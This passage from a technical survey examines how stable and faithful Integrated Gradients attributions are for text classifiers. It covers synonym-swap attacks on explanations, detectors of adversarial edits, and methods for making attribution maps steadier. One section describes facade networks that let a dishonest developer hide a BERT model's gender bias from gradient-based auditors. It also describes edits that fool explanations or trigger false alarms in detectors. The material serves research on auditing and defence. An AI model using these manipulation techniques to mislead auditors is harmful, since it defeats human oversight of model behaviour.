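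An earlier detector also suggests that most of the attribution map is unnecessary for detection. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) trained a classifier on the changes in a model's output when each word is removed, and found that only a few of these word scores carried a strong signal.

### Computing cost and access to the model

EGV takes more computation than a random vote because it uses IG. With 50 IG steps and ten variants, EGV needs 50 gradient computations per text, plus 11 classifications for the original and its variants. A random vote needs only the 11 classifications. EGV also requires access to the model's gradients, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only through an online interface.

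Detectors that use only the model's output avoid this restriction, but the number of queries they need varies widely. The deletion-based detector from 2022 queries the model once per word, or about 227 times for an average IMDB review. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs two queries. It finds suspicious words with a separate language model originally trained to identify which words in a text another model had replaced. It then masks the most suspicious words and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. Zhu and colleagues found that the separate model located the edits better than gradient-based attributions did.

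### Edits that the vote would miss

Zhu and colleagues explain that importance scores can miss an edited word because the attacker chooses words by their importance to the original label, while the defender sees only the new label. Suppose a linear model adds up word weights and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In "thin plot but superb acting", "thin" has a weight of −1, "superb" has +2 and the rest have 0, so the total is +1. The attacker replaces "superb" with "superlative", which has a weight of 0 because the model never learned it. The total falls to −1 and the label becomes negative.

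With a zero baseline, IG explains this model exactly. For the negative label, "thin" gets a score of 1 and "superlative" gets 0, so EGV would replace "thin" and might leave the edited word alone. If the synonym for "thin" has a weight of −0.6, the label stays negative, the vote is also negative, and EGV does not detect the attack. The IG scores are correct, because "superlative" contributes nothing to the negative label. But the attack worked by removing evidence, and IG does not show this because it compares the text with a blank input, not with the original sentence.

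A frequency-based detector could catch this edit by replacing the rare word "superlative" with a common synonym. Edits of this kind may be one reason the detector did so much better than EGV against PWWS on SST-2 with BERT. It is weaker against BAE, whose replacements come from a language model and are often common words.

EGV also needs a suitable synonym for the edited word. If an attacker replaces one politician's name with another's, no synonym will restore the original name. Huber and colleagues warn that detectors built on word scores may fail against attacks that add a negation or paraphrase a whole sentence, where no single word accounts for the change.

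EGV is not designed to detect explanation attacks. These attacks keep the predicted label, so the vote over the variants will usually give that label too. EGV will then pass the text however much its saliency map has changed, without warning a doctor who relies on the map.

The reported tests also don't measure how well EGV would do against an attacker who knows about it, because the four attacks were designed to fool only a classifier. Someone who could run the detector could discard every edit it flagged. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (2025) reported edits that change the prediction while leaving the explanation much the same. An attacker can also try to make the detector seem unreliable. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes edits that set off false alarms while the classifier still gives the right answer.

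A mathematical guarantee would hold even against an attacker who knows the detector. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves one for a classifier that takes a vote over many random groups of the input's words. If an attacker changes the label by editing at most T words, at least r of the edited words must be among the e highest-scoring ones. The theorem gives a value of r for each text. The edits can't change the vote of a group that contains no edited word, so every group that switches to the new label contains at least one, which raises the edited words' scores. IG's axioms don't imply a similar guarantee, since IG satisfies all of them in the linear example and still gives the edited word a score of zero.

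## Whether the explanation failed or the model changed its reasoning

Researchers who attack explanations treat an unchanged label as a sign that the model's reasoning has not changed. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that this is weak evidence. A sentiment classifier reduces a long calculation to one of two labels, so even a model choosing at random would repeat its label half the time. Researchers can therefore count an explanation as failed when it correctly reflects a change in the model's reasoning, and Ju and colleagues give the ExplainFooler experiments as an example of this mistake.

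This can happen even when the output stays the same, as in the two-word model f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). For the input (1, 1), IG gives each word 0.5. If an edit weakens the first word to 0.25, the output is still 1 because 0.25 + 1 is above the ceiling. On the line from (0, 0) to (0.25, 1), the sum reaches the ceiling at α = 0.8, so the average slope is 0.8 for both words. IG now gives the first word 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the second 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

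The new scores are right, because the model now needs the second word. Before the edit, deleting either word left the output at 1. Afterwards, deleting the first word still leaves it at 1, but deleting the second lowers it to 0.25. Other methods move in the same direction:

| Method | Scores for (1, 1) | Scores for (0.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
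| Deleting each word in turn | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.75 |

They differ on how far the scores should move, but a method whose scores stayed the same would have missed a real change. The example can't show how often such changes happen in trained classifiers.

### A classifier that selects its own words

To find out, Ju and colleagues needed to observe a model's reasoning without using an attribution method, since the reliability of those methods was in dispute. They built a two-stage classifier. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so the selection shows which words the decision rests on. On SST-2, the first stage selected 20% of the words, and the classifier was 85.6% accurate, close to the 86.4% of an ordinary BERT that the researchers trained for another test.

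They then adapted TextFooler to look for swaps that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. They measured the overlap between the old and new selections with an F1 score, which is 1 if the selections are the same and 0 if they share no words. A replacement counted as the same word as its original. They also ran the test on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

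| Dataset | Words selected | Overlap, 10% of words changed | Overlap, 20% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| MNLI, same sources as in training | 40% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, other sources | 40% | 0.52 | 0.43 |

With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had an edited version for which the classifier selected none of the original words. With 20% changed, the share was 50.5%. (A misprinted caption in the paper presents these two shares as similarity scores.)

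Two random selections of 20% of the words would have an average overlap of 0.20. In a 20-word sentence, two random selections of four words would share no words 38% of the time. When 20% of the words were changed, the classifier's new selection resembled the old one no more than a random selection would. The result was similar on MNLI, where the overlap expected by chance is 0.40. For these edits, it is hard to argue that the model reached its label in the same way as before.

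However, the swaps came from a search for the worst case, and Ju and colleagues don't report how random swaps would have affected the selection. An ordinary synonym might hardly change it. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's filters let through many edits that alter the meaning, and after such an edit even a very reliable model might select different words.

The classifier is also unusual because it must accept or reject each word outright, and it keeps only about four words of a typical review sentence. If "superb" and "wonderful" are almost equally useful to it, a slight disturbance can make it keep one instead of the other. An ordinary BERT reads every word and might shift its reliance only slightly. Ju and colleagues did not run IG on the two-stage classifier, which would be difficult because gradients don't pass through an all-or-nothing selection. The experiment therefore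 shows that a model can change its reasoning while keeping its label, but not whether IG's maps change when the reasoning does.

### Two explanations for nearly the same sentence

The opposing view starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. They state the assumption without defending it, and say it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs.

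Taken literally, the assumption fails in the two-word model if (1, 1) and (0.25, 1) count as similar. But that edit removed three quarters of the first word's value. If it had lowered the value only to 0.99, IG would have given about 0.497 and 0.503, almost the same scores as before. The assumption is much more reasonable for inputs whose numerical representations in the model are close. A synonym swap may look small to a reader but change the embeddings a lot, and no smaller edit is available because text can only change by whole letters or words. Jacovi and Goldberg mention this difficulty in applying stability tests to language.

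The strongest case for stability comes from the user's side. A doctor might see two patients' notes that differ in one harmless word. The model gives both patients the same diagnosis, but one map highlights the joint pain and the other highlights the patient's age. Even if both maps are accurate, the doctor can apply almost nothing from the first to the second. People usually want explanations to help them predict what a system will do in similar cases, and an explanation that holds only for one exact wording can't do that. This is a problem whether the fault lies in IG or in the model.

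A defender of IG can attribute every unstable map to a change in the model's reasoning, and nobody can refute this without independent evidence about the model. Ju and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the evidence against IG but provides no evidence that its maps are accurate.

An explanation method shouldn't necessarily remove these differences. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. If the model relies on different facts in two nearly identical cases, the judge needs to know, and matching explanations would hide it.

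Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, mathematically split the change in the map into two parts for methods that follow a path from a baseline to the input. At each step, the output rises or falls by some amount, which the method divides among the input numbers. An edit can change these amounts, and by changing the gradients it can also change how the method divides them. Myana and colleagues link the change in the amounts to the change that a faithful method should show. They designed their own method, tested on images, to limit the change in how the amounts are divided.

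In the two-word model, their method misses the real change. It divides each rise according to the slopes alone, and the two words always have equal slopes, so it gives 0.5 and 0.5 both before and after the edit. IG also multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, which the edit changed, so its attributions are less steady but more accurate in this case.

Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make stability tests fairer. One is to test explanations on models that resist adversarial edits, since these models' reasoning should change less. The other is to leave out low-confidence predictions, because the reasoning behind them may be more erratic. Neither guarantees that the reasoning stays the same. In the ExplainFooler experiments, the adversarially trained BERT had the least stable maps, and RoBERTa's maps changed although its confidence did not fall. In the two-word model, the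 output is at its maximum before and after the edit.

### Changing the model instead of the text

If the text stays the same, a change in its meaning can't explain a change in the map. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) kept the text fixed and changed the model. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give nearly equal outputs for all classes but have steep gradients at chosen words, such as the first word of every text. They then added its outputs to those of a BERT classifier. Because the facade adds nearly the same amount to every class, the merged model predicts almost the same labels as before, but its gradients come mostly from the facade.

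On SST-2, the merged and original models agreed on 99% of the labels. The plain gradient ranked the first word highest in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after it. For IG, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. Wang and colleagues credit implementation invariance for IG's resistance, since the two models have almost the same outputs. Completeness may also help, because if the facade's output is nearly the same for the text and the blank input, the IG scores it adds must sum to almost zero, even if its gradient at the text is very large.

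In a further experiment, the facade hid a model's bias from some methods. The researchers trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. They then merged it with a facade that drew attention to stop words. A gender pronoun's average share of the plain gradient's scores fell from 0.017 to 0.006, but its share of IG's scores rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023, so an auditor using IG could still have noticed the pronouns.

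IG did worse when Wang and colleagues retrained the original classifier to have small gradients before adding the facade. The first word then had the highest IG score in 47.8% of the SST-2 sentences, although accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. On a language-inference task, the share was 5.6%. The results don't include IG scores for the retrained classifier without the facade, so it is unclear how much of the change on SST-2 came from the facade rather than the retraining.

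Whether these maps are wrong depends on another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the plain gradient fails badly. But the merged model contains a second network with steep slopes, and the plain gradient measures them correctly, so the mistake is to read a slope as a word's contribution to the label.

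Ju and colleagues reply that such tricks work only if people apply attribution methods without looking inside the model. They see no good reason not to look, since deep networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their internals are inaccessible. This reply is fair for developers studying their own models, but much less convincing for outside auditors, whom Wang and colleagues had in mind. A dishonest developer could interleave the weights of the two networks and shuffle the rows and columns to disguise the result, although Wang and colleagues did not study how well this would hide the facade.

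### Why deleting words cannot settle the question

A common way to check a map is to delete the highest-scoring words and see how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If the map changes after a synonym swap, a researcher could run this check on both versions of the sentence. Such tests remain standard, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses several of them in its evaluation. But deleting words is itself a way of measuring their importance. A test that deletes one word at a time is the leave-one-out method, so it will tend to favour explanations that resemble leave-one-out.

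Ju and colleagues tested this with one BERT classifier on SST-2 and three explanation methods:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word.
- Marg replaces a word with alternatives that BERT considers likely and averages over them.
- HEDGE scores a phrase by padding out the rest of the sentence.

They then compared the three under different rules for removing words. In the table, a higher number is better.

| Method | Delete the top words | Replace the top words | Pad the low-ranked words |
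|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best under the rule closest to its own procedure, so a narrow win under one rule means little. But HEDGE came last under both deletion and replacement, and also on a second measure. It scored best only after the researchers designed a rule to suit it. A method that does badly under every ordinary rule probably deserves some suspicion.

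IG has the same problem, although this comparison did not include it. Using IG requires choosing a baseline to represent missing words, so a test that replaces words with padding will probably favour a padding baseline over a zero baseline.

A second difficulty is that a text with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) describe a classifier that rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 99.1%. IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking all three lowered the probability to 71.7%, but masking two more words, which left only "words", raised it to 94.8%. Because the label never changed, a test that masks words until the label changes would give IG the worst possible score, even though masking its top three words had the largest effect.

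The outcome also depends heavily on the model. Crothers and colleagues used IG to explain a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect toxic comments, whose F1 scores were almost equal (0.903 and 0.907). They masked words from the highest IG score to the lowest. The label never changed in 9% of the texts for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A label that never changes may therefore reflect reasonable model behavior rather than a poor explanation.

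Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can't compare the interpretability of different models but can still compare explanations of the same model. Ju and colleagues' results are a reason for more caution, since the ranking of their three methods changed on a single model. The problem also occurs with images. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), random masks changed a model's predictions even when most of the image content was still visible.

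One remedy is to train the model on masked texts, as Madsen and colleagues did in 2026. Their definition of faithfulness requires the scores to predict the effects of certain changes to the input, and training to have prepared the model for those changes. Masked texts are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the test is still circular because it favors explanation methods that themselves work by masking.

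### Planted cues

Human judgement can't establish the correct explanation either, because a model may ignore what a person would consider essential. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then replaced the questions with blanks. The model kept the same answer for 64.0% of the items. For many of those items, a faithful attribution map might give the question very little weight.

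A better approach is to insert a cue and check that the model uses it, as Bastings and colleagues did with artificial tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends their approach because it provides a known answer about the model rather than about human readers. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the inserted token always contradicted the original label, so the other words in the review are very unlikely to have caused the model's predictions.

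IG has had mixed results in such tests. At best, it found Bastings and colleagues' single token in 81% of the SST-2 sentences with BERT, while LIME found it in 98%. IG assigned almost no attribution to Lee and colleagues' trigger word.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used more natural cues. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and planted two actors' names in about 0.3% of the training texts, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. The model learned the connection, correctly classifying 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names but only 54.3% when the researchers inserted the name planted in negative reviews.

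They then took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the negative actor and one with a neutral name of the same length and gender. The versions differ only in the name, and the negative actor's name is known to influence the model more, at least on average. A faithful method should therefore give that name a larger score than the neutral one. This comes close to testing whether the map changes when the model's reliance does, which Ju and colleagues' experiment does not test.

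IG separated the planted names from the neutral ones less well than LIME or the researchers' own method did, whatever the share of planted names in training. The researchers' method takes its scores from the attention heads that carry the cue, so its success on this task is unsurprising, but LIME had no such advantage. The comparison used the absolute size of each score, so it doesn't show whether IG got the direction right. The planted name also flipped the label in many reviews, whereas an explanation attack leaves the label unchanged.

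IG did better in *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which uses sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". BERT had to identify the version, and the researchers measured how much of the attribution went to the gendered words. IG consistently beat the other explanation methods they tried on BERT, but did worse than a simple baseline that scores words by their statistical connection with the labels, without using the model.

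Wilming and colleagues define a correct explanation by the data, not by what the model used, so a low score could in principle mean that BERT relied on other words. But in the easier version of the task, the three versions of each sentence differ only in their gendered words. A model that ignored those words would give all three the same label and be right a third of the time, while the trained BERT models were about 99% accurate. They must have used the gendered words to tell the versions apart, although other words may have affected their confidence.

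Tests on larger language models look worse for IG but are harder to interpret. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. The score was the share of attribution on the words that supported the answer minus the share on the story. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more weight to the story than to the supporting words.

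The score counts every word of the story but only selected words of the science passage, so a map with equal scores for all words could do badly. With 20 words in each part and five supporting words, such a map would score 5/40 − 20/40 = −0.375, in the same range as IG. The shares add up to 1, so no method should score above 1 under this definition, but the published scores for Pramanik and colleagues' own method are between 4.25 and 5.10. The labels also mark where the answer is, but a model might have produced the answer without using the passage.

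The order of the passages may also matter, because the story comes first. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG scores in large language models concentrate on the earliest tokens, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their content, and concludes that IG works poorly for these models.

A more direct check is to change something inside the model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a second network has isolated. IG's importance ranking correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 to 0.28, and its scores did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The test covers internal features, not words, but it doesn't require deleting any text.

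Planted cues could also settle whether an attack made the explanation fail or changed the model's reasoning. A researcher could train a model on a cue that decides the label, choose texts in which IG ranks the cue first, and then misspell or replace only the other words. The researcher would then swap the cue for its opposite in each edited text and check that the label flips, which would confirm that the cue still decides it. If IG no longer ranked the cue first in the edited text, the explanation would be wrong, and a change in the model's reasoning could not justify the new ranking. Neither Bastings and colleagues nor Eshuijs and colleagues edited the surrounding words in this way.

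## Attempts to make word attributions more stable

Researchers have tried to improve word attributions by changing IG's path, training the model differently, or replacing IG with another method. Of the methods described here, only a change in training made IG attributions for text more stable under an attack that searches for word edits. The 2023 study of medical text classifiers that found this did not test whether the more stable attributions were also faithful. The new paths did better on faithfulness tests, but the experiments that introduced them did not include attacks on explanations.

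### Paths that pass near real words

IG's straight line from the baseline to the input crosses points that correspond to no word. The model never met such points in training, so its slopes there may reveal little about how it handles actual text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the line with a path that passes close to real words. Their method, Discretized IG, builds the path backwards from the input word:

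1. Look up the word's nearest neighbours in the model's embedding table.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor, preferring one that needs little adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's number and the baseline's.
4. Add the adjusted point to the path and search again from the anchor.
5. At each point, multiply the slope by the distance to the next point, and add up the results.

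Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the word is (1.0, 0.6), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (0.7, 0.8). The method keeps the anchor's 0.7 because it lies between 0 and 1.0. The anchor's 0.8 does not lie between 0 and 0.6, so the method replaces it with a value one step from the word towards the baseline. On a ten-step path that value is 0.54, so the path goes through (0.7, 0.54).

Sanyal and Ren tested faithfulness by replacing the 20% of words with the highest attributions with padding. For DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, this cut the predicted label's probability to a geometric average of about 64% of its original value using IG's attributions and 42% using Discretized IG's. Discretized IG did better than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. People shown highlighted sentences also preferred Discretized IG's explanations, which is evidence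 of plausibility.

It is less clear that nearness to related words caused the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the method kept about 90% of its advantage over IG on IMDB and 65% on another set of film reviews. They also report an average correlation of 0.32 between distance from real words and the faithfulness score, but they computed each of the nine correlations in that average from only three methods.

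The new path has drawbacks. For a 20-word sentence with 30 points and 500 neighbours, the search covers about 300,000 candidates. Adding points also sends the path through more words without making the sum more accurate. Going from 10 to 300 points raised the completeness error from 2.3% to 11.0%, while IG's error fell from 8.1% to 0.7%. Inserting midpoints between existing points reduces the error but slightly worsens the faithfulness score.

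A discretized path might even be less stable than a straight one, though the experiments did not measure this. A synonym has different neighbours from the original word, so a swap can change the first anchor and redirect the rest of the path.

### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, attributed the problem to IG moving all the words away from the baseline together, which means the points in between can represent a sentence with a quite different meaning. Sequential IG keeps every other word at its true value and moves only the word being scored, starting from a mask token. It adds up that word's scores, repeats the process for each remaining word, and then rescales all the word scores together.

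Enguehard compared the methods with both padding and mask baselines. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST-2. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted label's probability when the top 20% of the words are removed, and higher is better.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized IG | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
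| Sequential IG | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| IG | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Changing the baseline helped IG more than moving its path closer to real words did. With a mask baseline, plain IG beat Discretized IG on all three models, which undermines the original argument for a discretized path. The results on log-odds, another of Enguehard's measures, are harder to compare across baselines because the test itself probably also switched from padding to masks. The gradient multiplied by the embedding uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263 between the two sets of results.

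Sequential IG's lead over IG has a simpler explanation than better intermediate sentences. Enguehard shows that, before rescaling, the scores for one word's embedding add up to

F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

where F is the model's output. This is a leave-one-out score with a mask in place of a deletion. Two runs of the model give it exactly, whereas Sequential IG approximates it with 50 gradient computations. The method should therefore do well on tests that remove words, and it also inherits leave-one-out's weakness of giving no credit to two words when either one is enough.

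The same identity makes it doubtful that Sequential IG is more stable than IG. In the comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, leave-one-out maps were less stable than IG maps in almost every test. Enguehard did not run any attacks on explanations and wrote that there was "no reason to believe" Sequential IG would be more robust.

For a text of n words, Sequential IG takes n times as long as IG. On one graphics processor, explaining BERT's predictions for 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days. With only 10 steps per word, Sequential IG still scored 0.373 on SST-2 with BERT, compared with 0.352 for IG using a similar amount of computation.

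In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) proposed another curved path near real words for predictive language models. Their method beat existing ones on almost all measures in sentiment classification and question answering. The measures were again log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency (how well the top words alone preserve the prediction), so the gain is in faithfulness.

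### Training the model to keep its maps steady

A better integration path will not remove instability that comes from the model. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) therefore trained medical text classifiers in two ways meant to make their attributions more stable.

Adversarial training adds edited texts that are hard to classify. The other method, called FAR, also penalises changes in the IG map. For an original text and its edited version, it minimises

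(1 − δ) × classification loss + δ × distance between the two IG maps

with δ set to 0.85 for abstracts of cancer research and 0.7 for patients' reviews of drugs. A higher δ puts more weight on steady maps and less on correct labels.

Ivankay and colleagues tested the models using an attack similar to TransformerExplanationAttack, with two main changes. Their attack ranks words by a gradient, which is faster than blanking each word but requires access to the model's internals. It also takes replacements from language models chosen for each type of text. In hospital discharge summaries, the ordinary DistilBERT's top five predictions included the original word 58% of the time, compared with 87% for a model trained on clinical text.

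The attack could change at most 5% of the words in the abstracts and reviews, and 0.5% in the discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between the IG maps before and after the attack, k is the robustness constant (lower is better), and F1 is the classifier's score on unedited text.

| Texts | Training | Similarity | k | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
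| Cancer abstracts | Ordinary | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Cancer abstracts | Adversarial | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Cancer abstracts | FAR | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | Ordinary | 0.48 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| Drug reviews | Adversarial | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Drug reviews | FAR | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | Ordinary | 0.00 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries | Adversarial | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

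FAR made the IG maps much steadier on both datasets where it was used. Accuracy did not fall on drug reviews, but F1 fell by nine points on cancer abstracts, mainly because the classifier assigned more wrong labels, which lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.62.

Adversarial training alone helped a great deal on the abstracts. This result compares versions of the same model, unlike the ExplainFooler result for adversarially trained BERT. The training barely changed the similarity between attributions on drug reviews and did not change it on discharge summaries. On the summaries, k improved only because its denominator changed, as the attacked texts for the retrained model were slightly less similar to the originals.

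One drug reviewer "didn't feel much better or happier" on an antidepressant. Replacing "happier" with "anything" left the ordinary classifier's probability for its label at 1.0, but the similarity between the attribution maps before and after the edit was −0.32. Other edits change the meaning more. In a review of a diabetes drug, the attack changed "amazing results" to "numerous results" and "hair loss" to "scalp loss", yet the medical sentence encoder still scored the two texts as identical in meaning (1.0). A classifier trained to give such pairs the same map could learn to ignore real differences in meaning.

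FAR was also tested against an attack very close to the one used in training, with the same source of replacements, number of candidates and limit on edits. Ivankay and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might still succeed. A control with random edits would have shown whether the training also made the maps more stable under ordinary edits.

The study tested stability and left other aspects of faithfulness to future work. FAR could have trained the classifier to rely on the same words before and after an edit, or it could have reshaped the gradients so that IG no longer revealed a change. The experiment with facade networks showed that a model's gradients can change a great deal while its labels hardly change. FAR penalised only changes in IG, but it also raised the similarity of the attention weights on cancer abstracts from 0.66 to 0.86. This is some evidence that the classifier itself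 changed, though a test with a planted cue would give a clearer answer.

FAR needs a lot of memory because it must differentiate through the IG calculation. Ivankay and colleagues used four A100 graphics processors and report no FAR results for the long discharge summaries.

### A cheaper training method, tested on images

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose making attributions steadier by using a larger learning rate in ordinary training. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Gradient maps change quickly where the model's output is strongly curved, because the slope differs from one point to the next. Large steps tend to steer training away from narrow valleys in the loss and towards flatter ones. Under idealised assumptions, the paper proves that this also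 lowers the largest curvature with respect to the input.

The researchers searched for small changes to images that turned the attribution map as far as possible from its original direction. They scored this sensitivity from 0 to about 2, where lower is better. On Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, the larger learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 for a convolutional network and from 0.11 to 0.07 for a vision transformer. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83% for the convolutional network and from 67% to 73% for the transformer. Training took about as long as usual, while directly penalising curvature took about four times as long.

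One alternative, replacing the convolutional network's activation functions after training, reduced its sensitivity to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than chance.

Mehrpanah and colleagues used only image datasets and trained their models from scratch. They list pretrained transformers, the usual starting point for text classifiers, as future work. Low curvature around the original input may not help against synonym swaps, which can move an embedding a long way. Their gains also often failed to carry over to maps made from attention weights, though this doesn't necessarily affect IG, since gradient maps of the vision transformer did become steadier. The study included IG among its attribution methods, but it measured sensitivity, accuracy and the resources used in training, not faithfulness.

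### Attributions for models that generate text

A classifier produces one label per text, but a text-generating model produces one token at a time. To use IG on such a model, a researcher picks one output token and explains its log-probability given the preceding text. With 50 steps per map, explaining each token of a 100-token answer takes 5,000 gradient computations. Explaining the sum of the log-probabilities takes only 50, though each one takes longer. Because IG is linear, the resulting map is the sum of the separate maps, so it doesn't show how much a prompt word contributed to a particular output token.

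Choosing a baseline is also harder for models such as GPT-2, which have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding instead, but padding gave much worse IG maps than masks in the BERT-type models. In an explanation attack, an edited prompt may also change the model's answer, so the experimenter must decide whether to require the same answer or to keep explaining the original token even if the model would no longer choose it.

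Pramanik and colleagues argue that gradients alone are not enough for these models. Their method, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), scores input token i by

Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

Here M is the input token's share of the information that flows to the output position through attention. S measures curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. I measures how much the probabilities for the output token shift when the input token is masked.

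The HETA paper motivates its curvature term with the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). The output is zero everywhere between the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0), so IG assigns zero to both variables, even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The example is weak support for HETA because the output is the same at both ends, so there is no difference for IG to attribute, and the curvature at (0, 0) is also zero.

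### HETA under noise and rephrasing

Pramanik and colleagues tested stability on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, using questions about characters' motives in short stories. In one test they added random noise to the embeddings and measured the standard deviation of each token's score. In the other they rewrote sentences from active to passive voice, matched up the words, and calculated the rank correlation between the two versions' attribution maps.

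| Version | Variation under noise (lower is better) | Active–passive correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Curvature only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| Masking only | 0.022 | 0.70 |

HETA's curvature term, which gives the method its name, is its least stable part when used on its own. Masking alone did slightly better than full HETA under noise, but full HETA did much better under rephrasing.

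A chart in the paper shows HETA ahead of other methods on both the noise and rephrasing tests, but the tables give no IG scores for either test. The noise measure also depends on the size of the attributions. Halving them all would halve the variation without making them any more stable, so methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same scale. The rephrasing test is more useful because it changes the wording while largely preserving the meaning. Neither test searches for the most damaging edit, as an explanation attack would.

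The paper does give IG's results on other tests:

| Test | IG | HETA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC, GPT-J | 1.87 | 10.3 |
| Deletion test, GPT-J | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Insertion test, GPT-J | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Evidence among the top five tokens, average of four models | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Largest change in evaluation scores across generation settings | 2.3–4.6% | 0.6–0.9% |

The first three rows are for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on texts in which distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Soft-NC perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how the output changes. HETA's score is more than five times IG's on Soft-NC but only about 15% higher on the deletion test. The larger gap may be partly due to the scaling problem that Huang and Chan corrected in an earlier test.

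The fourth row is stronger evidence because the test changed the model's internal state. Pramanik and colleagues copied internal activations from a text containing the evidence for an answer into a matched text without it, then checked whether the method ranked an evidence token in its top five. HETA still reached 0.77 without its curvature term, so most of its lead over IG came from its other two parts. The last row covers settings such as the randomness of word choice rather than edits to the input, so it is not evidence of stability under misspellings or synonym swaps.

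HETA doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it is slower than other methods. Pramanik and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1.4 times as long as methods based on gradients or masking. For GPT-J, HETA took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. Approximating the curvature and processing the text in overlapping windows cut this to 580 seconds but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.55.
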